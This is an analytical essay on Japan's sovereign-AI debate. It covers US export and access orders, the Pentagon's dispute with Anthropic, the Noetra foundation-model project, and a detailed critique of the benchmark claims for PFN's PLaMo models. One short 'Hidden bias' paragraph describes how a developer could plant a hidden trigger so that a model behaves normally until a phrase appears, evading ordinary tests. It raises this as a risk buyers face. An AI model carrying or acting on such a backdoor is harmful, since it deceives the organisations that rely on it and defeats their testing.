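The order is better evidence of what the US government can do. It cut off allies without notice, and politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands began describing access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Hosting the models in Japan would not have helped, because the order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. The 6 to 7 trillion yen that Taira says large technology companies are investing in data centres in Japan is therefore less reassuring.

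It is harder to judge whether something similar will happen again and last longer. While the order was in force, two Daiwa researchers traced it to the Trump administration's fear that AI was approaching a level that directly affects national security (Nitta and Tanabe 2026, *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*). That fear will probably grow as models improve. After Fable's return, the same researchers suggested that commercial pressure had also played a part in the return, because Chinese models were catching up quickly and a long suspension would have cost American companies sales (Tanabe and Nitta 2026, *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*). The same pressure would make a long, general ban on sales to Japan expensive for the United States.

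Selective access to the strongest models seems a more lasting problem. According to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”*, Taira said in May that developers were starting to offer such models only to trusted partners. He said Japan had to avoid being left out and work with like-minded countries to gain negotiating power. Taira's answer to this problem is more convincing than Okanohara's. A bank that needs Mythos to find holes in its software before attackers do can't get the same help from a model that is a year behind.

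The Japanese government rethought what it means by sovereign AI after the June order, but its main spending and procurement plans predate the order, which only gave it a better argument for them. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (2025) reported the 1 trillion yen plan in December 2025. In March 2026 the government set out a trial of domestic LLMs in Gennai, its AI system for civil servants, to run from around August 2026 to March 2027. It plans to buy the best of them from fiscal 2027, and one stated purpose is to create steady demand for Japanese AI, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026).

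### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Okanohara also cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how politics can disrupt the supply of AI. In April he said Claude had been temporarily labelled a supply-chain risk and excluded, but the label has lasted longer than that suggests. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

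In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is weak evidence that Japan might lose access, since here a customer rejected a supplier. The court's reasoning matters more, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and a Japanese ministry could worry about the same thing when it relies on an American service. But Anthropic is an American company, so buying from a domestic supplier did not remove the risk for the Pentagon. The ministry would be better protected by keeping the parameters on its own machines and deciding when to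 update them, which it could also do with a foreign open-weight model.

### If nobody can take back a downloaded model

Neither dispute would have stopped a Japanese company from running a model it had already downloaded. No foreign government can switch off a copy on a Japanese server, though Japan's government could still forbid its own agencies to use a Chinese model. It is therefore fair to ask what Japan gains by training a model from scratch, and defenders of the policy can give three answers.

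Foreign developers may stop releasing new versions of their open models. Okanohara expects many future models to stay private, and he may well be right about the most capable ones. But many companies in the United States and China currently release open models, and Japan would run out of new ones only if they all stopped. Even then, Japanese engineers could continue training the last good release, much as PFN started its larger PLaMo 2 models from the weights of smaller ones. They would need computers, data and experience of large training runs, but they would have little reason to start again from random parameters. The lack of new releases would also affect PFN, because it used a foreign open model to generate most of PLaMo 2's mathematics data.

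**Hidden bias.** A company that adapts a foreign model usually knows little about the data used to train it. Further training can change the model's answers to the questions the company thinks to test, but leave its other behaviour unchanged. A malicious developer could even train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to uncover this. The defence ministry, for example, therefore has a good reason to want a model whose whole history it can inspect.

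It is a weaker reason for most companies. In ITmedia's *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない* (2026), the security specialist Yuya Nakamoto says that the strength of a model's safeguards varies greatly by developer, model and version. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, whichever country it comes from, and attackers have also bypassed those of American models. Nakamoto was talking about cyberattacks, but the same approach makes sense for bias, because a buyer learns more by testing the particular model than by asking where it comes from. Training from scratch doesn't rule out inherited bias either if the developer uses large public datasets that nobody has read in full, or text generated by another company's model.

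The loss of know-how is the best of the three answers. Engineers who adapt models learn how to prepare data, post-train a model and run it for customers, but not how to choose a design, mix trillions of tokens of training text or rescue a huge training run that starts to fail weeks in. If Japanese companies only adapted foreign models for five years, they would have few people left who could do those things, and it would be too late to train them once new open models stopped appearing.

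But a country can keep those skills without competing at the frontier. Engineers can learn many of them by training small models from scratch, and more from an occasional larger run. On this view, PLaMo might be worth paying for because of what its engineers learn, even if it is poor value as a product compared with a free model of the same size. The public gets more for its money if the engineers share what they learn, as the GENIAC participants are supposed to do. This is a much weaker reason for the state to pay for a very large model that does roughly what a free one does.

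### The trillion-yen project

The Japanese government nevertheless plans to spend up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) over five years on a domestic foundation model. The project gets 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). The first payment is nearly two-fifths of the maximum, so the state is committing much of the money before there is a model to judge.

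NEDO, which also funds GENIAC, runs the project for METI. According to MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026), NEDO selected two research teams, one led by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. Noetra leads the development of the model. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had founded the company by April 2026, each with a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji Press's *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* (2026). By July it had 44 investors.

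PFN is to supply people and technology. The plan already mentioned its engineers in December 2025, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) reports that METI's announcement of 30 June named PFN and SoftBank as the companies whose engineers would join. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026) reports that the founders were aiming for a trillion-parameter model. PFE had set out to test that size in 2024, so Noetra may finally let PFN put its preparations to use. It could also draw some of PFN's most experienced people away from PLaMo.

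Noetra has partly accepted the critics' case. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that Noetra's engineers will build a general-purpose model for factories because Japan finds it increasingly hard to catch up with American and Chinese companies in areas such as cyber defence. This follows Taira's view of what Japan should make. For security reasons, Noetra also wants to develop the model itself without relying on outside models, which follows Okanohara's approach.

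The project was still at an early stage in late 2026. Noetra started full-scale research in July, using computers that providers in Japan already operate. It plans a first language model in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, a model that handles text, images, video and sound together by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. Work on its own data centre is due to start in April 2027, and the centre should open in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Most of the promised computing power is therefore more than a year away, and Noetra will have to build its early models without it.

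The data centre also brings back the problem of foreign supply, because it will use Nvidia chips bought with state money. In April Okanohara said that US officials were considering whether to require countries that buy large numbers of AI chips to invest in the United States. The chips will be about as hard to take back as a downloaded model once they are running in Japan, but the project depends on American export policy until they arrive.

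## How good PLaMo's Japanese is

Okanohara describes PLaMo's Japanese as among the best in the world. Being good at Japanese can mean writing fluently and doing exactly what a user asks, knowing a lot about Japan, translating well, or solving hard problems set in Japanese, and PLaMo is much better at some of these than at others. PFN measured almost all the scores itself, and its staff wrote some of the tests.

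### PLaMo-100B and GPT-4 in 2024

PLaMo-100B was the first model that PFN claimed could match a frontier model. Abe and colleagues compared the post-trained version with GPT-4 on Jaster, a collection of Japanese tests with short answers. With no worked examples, PLaMo scored 0.738 and GPT-4 scored 0.722. With four examples, PLaMo scored 0.775 and GPT-4 scored 0.772.

These are averages over six categories, and PLaMo's lead comes entirely from one of them, the basic analysis of Japanese text, where it scored 0.579 to GPT-4's 0.255 without examples. Without that category, GPT-4 leads by 0.816 to 0.770. GPT-4 was far better at mathematics and at answering factual questions, although Abe and colleagues name only mathematics as a weakness of PLaMo.

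They also used Rakuda, a set of 40 questions on Japanese geography, politics, history and society. GPT-4 judged the two models' answers to each question twice, in both orders, because a judge may favour the answer it reads first. PLaMo won 42 comparisons, lost 36 and tied 2. That margin could easily be chance, so PLaMo discussed Japan about as well as GPT-4 did. On Japanese MT-Bench, where an LLM marks open-ended conversations out of ten, PLaMo scored 7.78 and GPT-4 8.93. PLaMo scored higher than GPT-4 in the humanities (9.75 to 8.55) but much lower in programming (4.95 to 9.10).

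### Writing and following instructions

PFN measures written Japanese with its own test, pfgen-bench. Imajo, Suzuki, Mikami and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 questions on 13 school subjects, based on the Japanese curriculum. They collected answers from several LLMs and kept the good ones as references. A model's score depends on how close its answers are to these references in fluency, truthfulness and helpfulness. They built the test because LLM judges gave high marks even to answers in English, so those marks were a poor measure of a model's Japanese. They have published the scoring code and disclose that they work for PLaMo's developer.

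PLaMo 2.0 31B scored 0.890 on this test after post-training, compared with 0.804 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 0.795 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.754 for Qwen3-32B, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report*. Its lead over Mistral's model is mostly in helpfulness (0.767 against 0.505), and the two are almost equal in fluency (0.951 against 0.929). PFN had used pfgen-bench to choose which version of PLaMo to keep while extending the model to longer texts, which probably inflates PLaMo's score a little.

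M-IFEval, a benchmark PFN did not write, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as answering only in hiragana or using fewer than 40 kanji. PLaMo 2.0 31B scored 0.677 on the Japanese part, compared with 0.629 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and 0.610 for gpt-4o-mini. On the harder ELYZA-tasks-100, PLaMo scored slightly below Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B because it made mistakes in multi-step problems.

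PFN tested PLaMo 3.0 Prime on JFBench, its own test of how well models follow instructions in Japanese. Each prompt contains one, two, four or eight constraints, and PFN generated 200 prompts for each number. Imamura reports in *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました* that the trial version beat two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. But PFN had trained PLaMo on data based on JFBench, so PLaMo's lead over the same two models on IFBench, an English test from outside PFN, is better evidence that it follows instructions well.

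PFN compared the full version of PLaMo with similarly priced models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and said it matched or beat them in instruction following, conversation, tool use and medicine. GPT-5.4 Mini and Haiku are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, so this claim is much weaker than saying PLaMo matches frontier models.

Morishige, an engineer at another company, tried the model but did not rerun the benchmarks. When asked to describe itself in about 50 characters, PLaMo wrote about 135 with reasoning off and 38 with it on. The second answer took 23 seconds instead of 4 and used 754 tokens instead of 60. This was a single attempt in each mode, but it suggests that PLaMo's ability to follow instructions depends partly on slow, token-heavy reasoning.

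Frontier models also often fail to follow complicated Japanese instructions. *neoAI-InstructBench* (Kawamoto, Itai and Otsuki, 2026) combines requirements like those of real users, such as writing in bullet points, avoiding jargon and including a metaphor. GPT-5.2 completed only 67% of the tasks. Rules about spelling and format were especially difficult, so a developer that concentrates on Japanese may still have room to do better.

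### Knowledge of Japan and the effect of Japanese text

The PLaMo 2 report also helps show what Japanese training data improves. PFN tested its own pre-trained models alongside foreign models, some of which Japanese developers had adapted. JMMLU, the broadest test, consists mainly of English exam questions translated into Japanese, but has a separate group about Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history. JHumanEval tests programming from instructions in Japanese.

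| Model | JMMLU, all subjects | JMMLU, Japan only | pfgen-bench | JHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 2 31B | 0.672 | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.786 | 0.84 | 0.587 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, adapted by ABEJA | 0.802 | 0.91 | 0.774 | 0.463 |
| PLaMo 2.1 8B | 0.635 | 0.87 | 0.725 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.79 | 0.560 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapted by Swallow | 0.600 | 0.87 | 0.702 | 0.232 |

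PLaMo beats the unadapted Qwen models of similar size on questions about Japan and in writing Japanese, but loses to them on general knowledge and programming. The gap is widest in Japanese history, where PLaMo 2 31B scored 0.78 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.62. On idioms they scored about the same, 0.97 and 0.96. Qwen evidently handles Japanese well enough but has less knowledge of Japan.

The most informative comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and the version that ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, trained further. Both started from the same parameters, so the extra training accounts for the difference. ABEJA's version caught up with PLaMo on the questions about Japan and closed about four-fifths of the gap on pfgen-bench. It also kept Qwen's large lead in general knowledge but became clearly worse at programming. Japanese training data seems to make a model better at writing Japanese and more knowledgeable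 about Japan, but a developer can get most of that benefit by adapting a foreign model.

Training from scratch in Japan doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sarashina2 7B, from SoftBank's model-building subsidiary, scored only 0.67 on the Japan questions, below Qwen3-8B. PFN's engineers could not explain why. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current ones.

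### Reasoning in Japanese

PFN's engineers think general knowledge and programming depend little on language, so Qwen can use what it learned mainly from English and Chinese to answer questions in Japanese. That would explain why Qwen beats PLaMo on most of JMMLU. If they're right, a developer can't fix weak reasoning just by adding Japanese text.

The reasoning mode in PLaMo 3.0 Prime greatly improved its mathematics. According to Imamura, the trial version was still far behind Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science questions), and tasks that required choosing among several tools over several turns. PFN let the other two models reason for up to 32,768 tokens and PLaMo for up to 12,288, which may account for some of the difference.

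The trial version also did most of its reasoning in English, even when the question and the final answer were in Japanese. Imamura attributes this to the training data. He says reasoning in Japanese could save many tokens and make the wording more consistent, because the model would not have to switch between languages.

Imamura illustrates the progress with a river-crossing puzzle in Japanese. The Buddha has to ferry a snake, a toad and a spider across one at a time, without leaving the snake alone with the toad or the toad alone with the spider. The older PLaMo 2.2 Prime failed on the first move. Imamura says the new model solved the puzzle, but its answer lists only six of the seven crossings needed, leaving out the Buddha's last trip back to fetch the toad. The approach was right and the Japanese was fluent, so a reader could easily miss the mistake, as Imamura apparently did.

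### PLaMo 3.0 Fin

PLaMo 3.0 Fin, PFN's 8B model for banks and brokers, is a good recent example of how local knowledge and general ability can come apart. The main test, japanese-lm-fin-harness, measures financial knowledge in Japanese. PFN's base model averaged 48.0 on it, and the finished Fin model 55.8. FinWave Japan gives these results for Fin and four foreign open-weight models, all from tests that PFN ran:

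| Model | Financial knowledge | Second financial test (pfmt-bench-fin-ja) | Use of tools in financial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin | 55.8 | 8.35 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1 | 8.53 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 62.8 | 8.11 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6 | not given | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.0 | 7.83 | 67.1 |

PLaMo beat Qwen3.5-9B by 14 points on the exam for securities representatives, which is one part of the main test. The exam is about Japan's securities system and how brokers work within it, which foreign training data probably covers thinly. PLaMo's financial training gave it an advantage in this very Japanese subject, but Qwen's greater general ability put it 4.3 points ahead overall.

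Some of the 7.8-point gain may have little to do with finance. PFN compared a finished model with a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and that training alone can raise scores a lot. For example, post-training raised PLaMo-100B's score on Jaster from 0.542 to 0.738 when the prompts contained no worked examples.

PFN doesn't report how Qwen3.5-9B performs after the same financial training, which a bank choosing a model would also want to know. Qwen scored 60.1 without that training, and ABEJA's experience suggests that extra Japanese text would help it, so Qwen might well beat PLaMo after the same training.

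PFN acknowledges that when many tools are available, Fin often fails to choose one and reasons for so long that it never answers. In the tool test, between 5 and 10 of 540 attempts ran until they hit the length limit. The model can also give plausible but false answers on topics outside its knowledge, so PFN recommends checking important facts with a search tool or database and having a person review the answer. This advice is sensible, but it somewhat weakens the case for PLaMo. If a bank's model can look up the securities rules, it needs less built-in knowledge of them, and skill with tools matters more. Qwen and Gemma both scored higher than PLaMo on tool use.

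### Translation

Researchers usually score a machine translation by comparing it with one that a person wrote. The simplest methods count overlapping text. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, while chrF counts matching sequences of characters, which is convenient for Japanese because it has no spaces between words. The chrF score is

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the machine translation's character sequences that also occur in the human one, and $R$ is the share of the human translation's sequences that occur in the machine's. Researchers commonly set $\beta$ to 2, which gives $R$ more weight and so makes missing text more costly. Both methods punish a good translation that happens to use different words.

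Newer methods are designed to assess meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words that are similar but not identical. COMET is a neural network trained to predict the scores people would give. In GEMBA-MQM, an LLM lists a translation's errors and rates the severity of each. In *PLaMo Translate* (Imajo, Hirano, Nozawa and colleagues, 2025), PFN's researchers tested their first translation model with all five methods. They report that the model matched or beat its base model and other LLMs, with the clearest gain on GEMBA-MQM, which they consider close to human judgement.

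Small differences in these scores can be hard to interpret. On a standard news translation test, PLaMo 2 31B had COMET scores of 0.907 and 0.826, apparently one for each translation direction, compared with 0.895 and 0.824 for Qwen2.5-32B. Developers can also train a model to score well on an automatic metric. While preparing PLaMo 2's post-training data, PFN generated 16 translations of each English conversation and kept the one with the best score from MetricX-24, a scoring network similar to COMET.

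Preferred Networks (PFN) launched PLaMo 3 Translate, which handles 53 languages, on 7 October 2026. PFN's *plamo-3-translate* says the previous model wrote fluent Japanese but translated rather freely and occasionally added or dropped information. According to Yang's *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型* (2026), PFN says the 31B version of the new model has a higher average score on four translation tests than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. About 30% of the training data was Japanese.

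This is PFN's strongest claim about any current PLaMo model, since the rivals are recent frontier models. It is also plausible, because a developer can devote all of a small model's training to one task. In PFN's example, someone writes, "I realize this adds another step for you", and then asks for a revised quote. PLaMo turns the first sentence into the polite formula that a Japanese office worker would normally put before a request. An unnamed rival service translates that sentence almost word for word, which is accurate but awkward. One chosen example can't show that PLaMo is generally better, but it illustrates the naturalness PFN is aiming for.

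PFN released the parameters of PLaMo 3 Translate on 5 November in four sizes, from 0.8B to 31B. In *PLaMo 3 Translate*, PFN says that even the smallest beats specialised translation models more than 30 times its size, both between Japanese and English and between Japanese and other languages. PFN compared it with Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's Hy-MT2, and the tests included one of PFN's own, according to PLaMo翻訳's *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026). In a demonstration, the 0.8B model translated English on a phone in flight mode, which a user with confidential documents may value more than a slightly better score.

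The Digital Agency planned to offer PLaMo Translate through the government's Gennai system to its own staff from December 2025 and to other ministries from 2026. Preferred Networks presents the service as a way to translate administrative documents. The adoption is evidence that an important customer finds it useful, but not that it is better than foreign services.

The Gennai trial of domestic LLMs can't settle that either, because it includes no foreign model and its version of PLaMo is a generation old. The trial covers PLaMo 2.0 Prime, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2 and Fujitsu's Takane 32B, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. It may show which of the three models civil servants prefer.

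### Outside tests and the range of Japanese

A fair comparison would need someone other than PFN to test PLaMo and current frontier models under the same conditions. Swallow LLM, a project that adapts foreign models to Japanese, runs a public leaderboard with six Japanese and six English tests. One large update added GPT-5, o3, Qwen3 and several Japanese adaptations of foreign models, but no PLaMo model.

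Human marking would help too. In *日本語を対象とした LLMの大規模人手評価*, Inoue, Ando, Goto and colleagues had people rate ten LLMs' answers to 484 Japanese prompts on five criteria. They cite research in which swapping the order of two answers greatly changed an LLM judge's verdicts. But human marking is expensive, and they don't expect researchers to give up automatic judges soon.

None of the PLaMo tests measures whether foreign models narrow Japanese expression, as Okanohara fears. The instruction tests check whether a model follows instructions, and the translation tests check whether it conveys the meaning. On pfgen-bench, a model scores well by writing something close to the reference answers, so one that always chose the most conventional wording could do very well. PLaMo's translation of the email sounds natural because it uses a stock phrase, but a model that used the same phrase in every email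 would sound just as natural each time.

To test the claim, researchers could give several models the same writing tasks many times, count how many different words and constructions each uses, and compare the results with what a large group of Japanese people write. Qwen2.5-32B and ABEJA's version of it would be a good first pair because they differ only in their later training. If ABEJA's version used a wider range of Japanese, that would support Okanohara's view that Japanese training data protects variety. It would also mean that adapting a foreign model can provide some of that protection.
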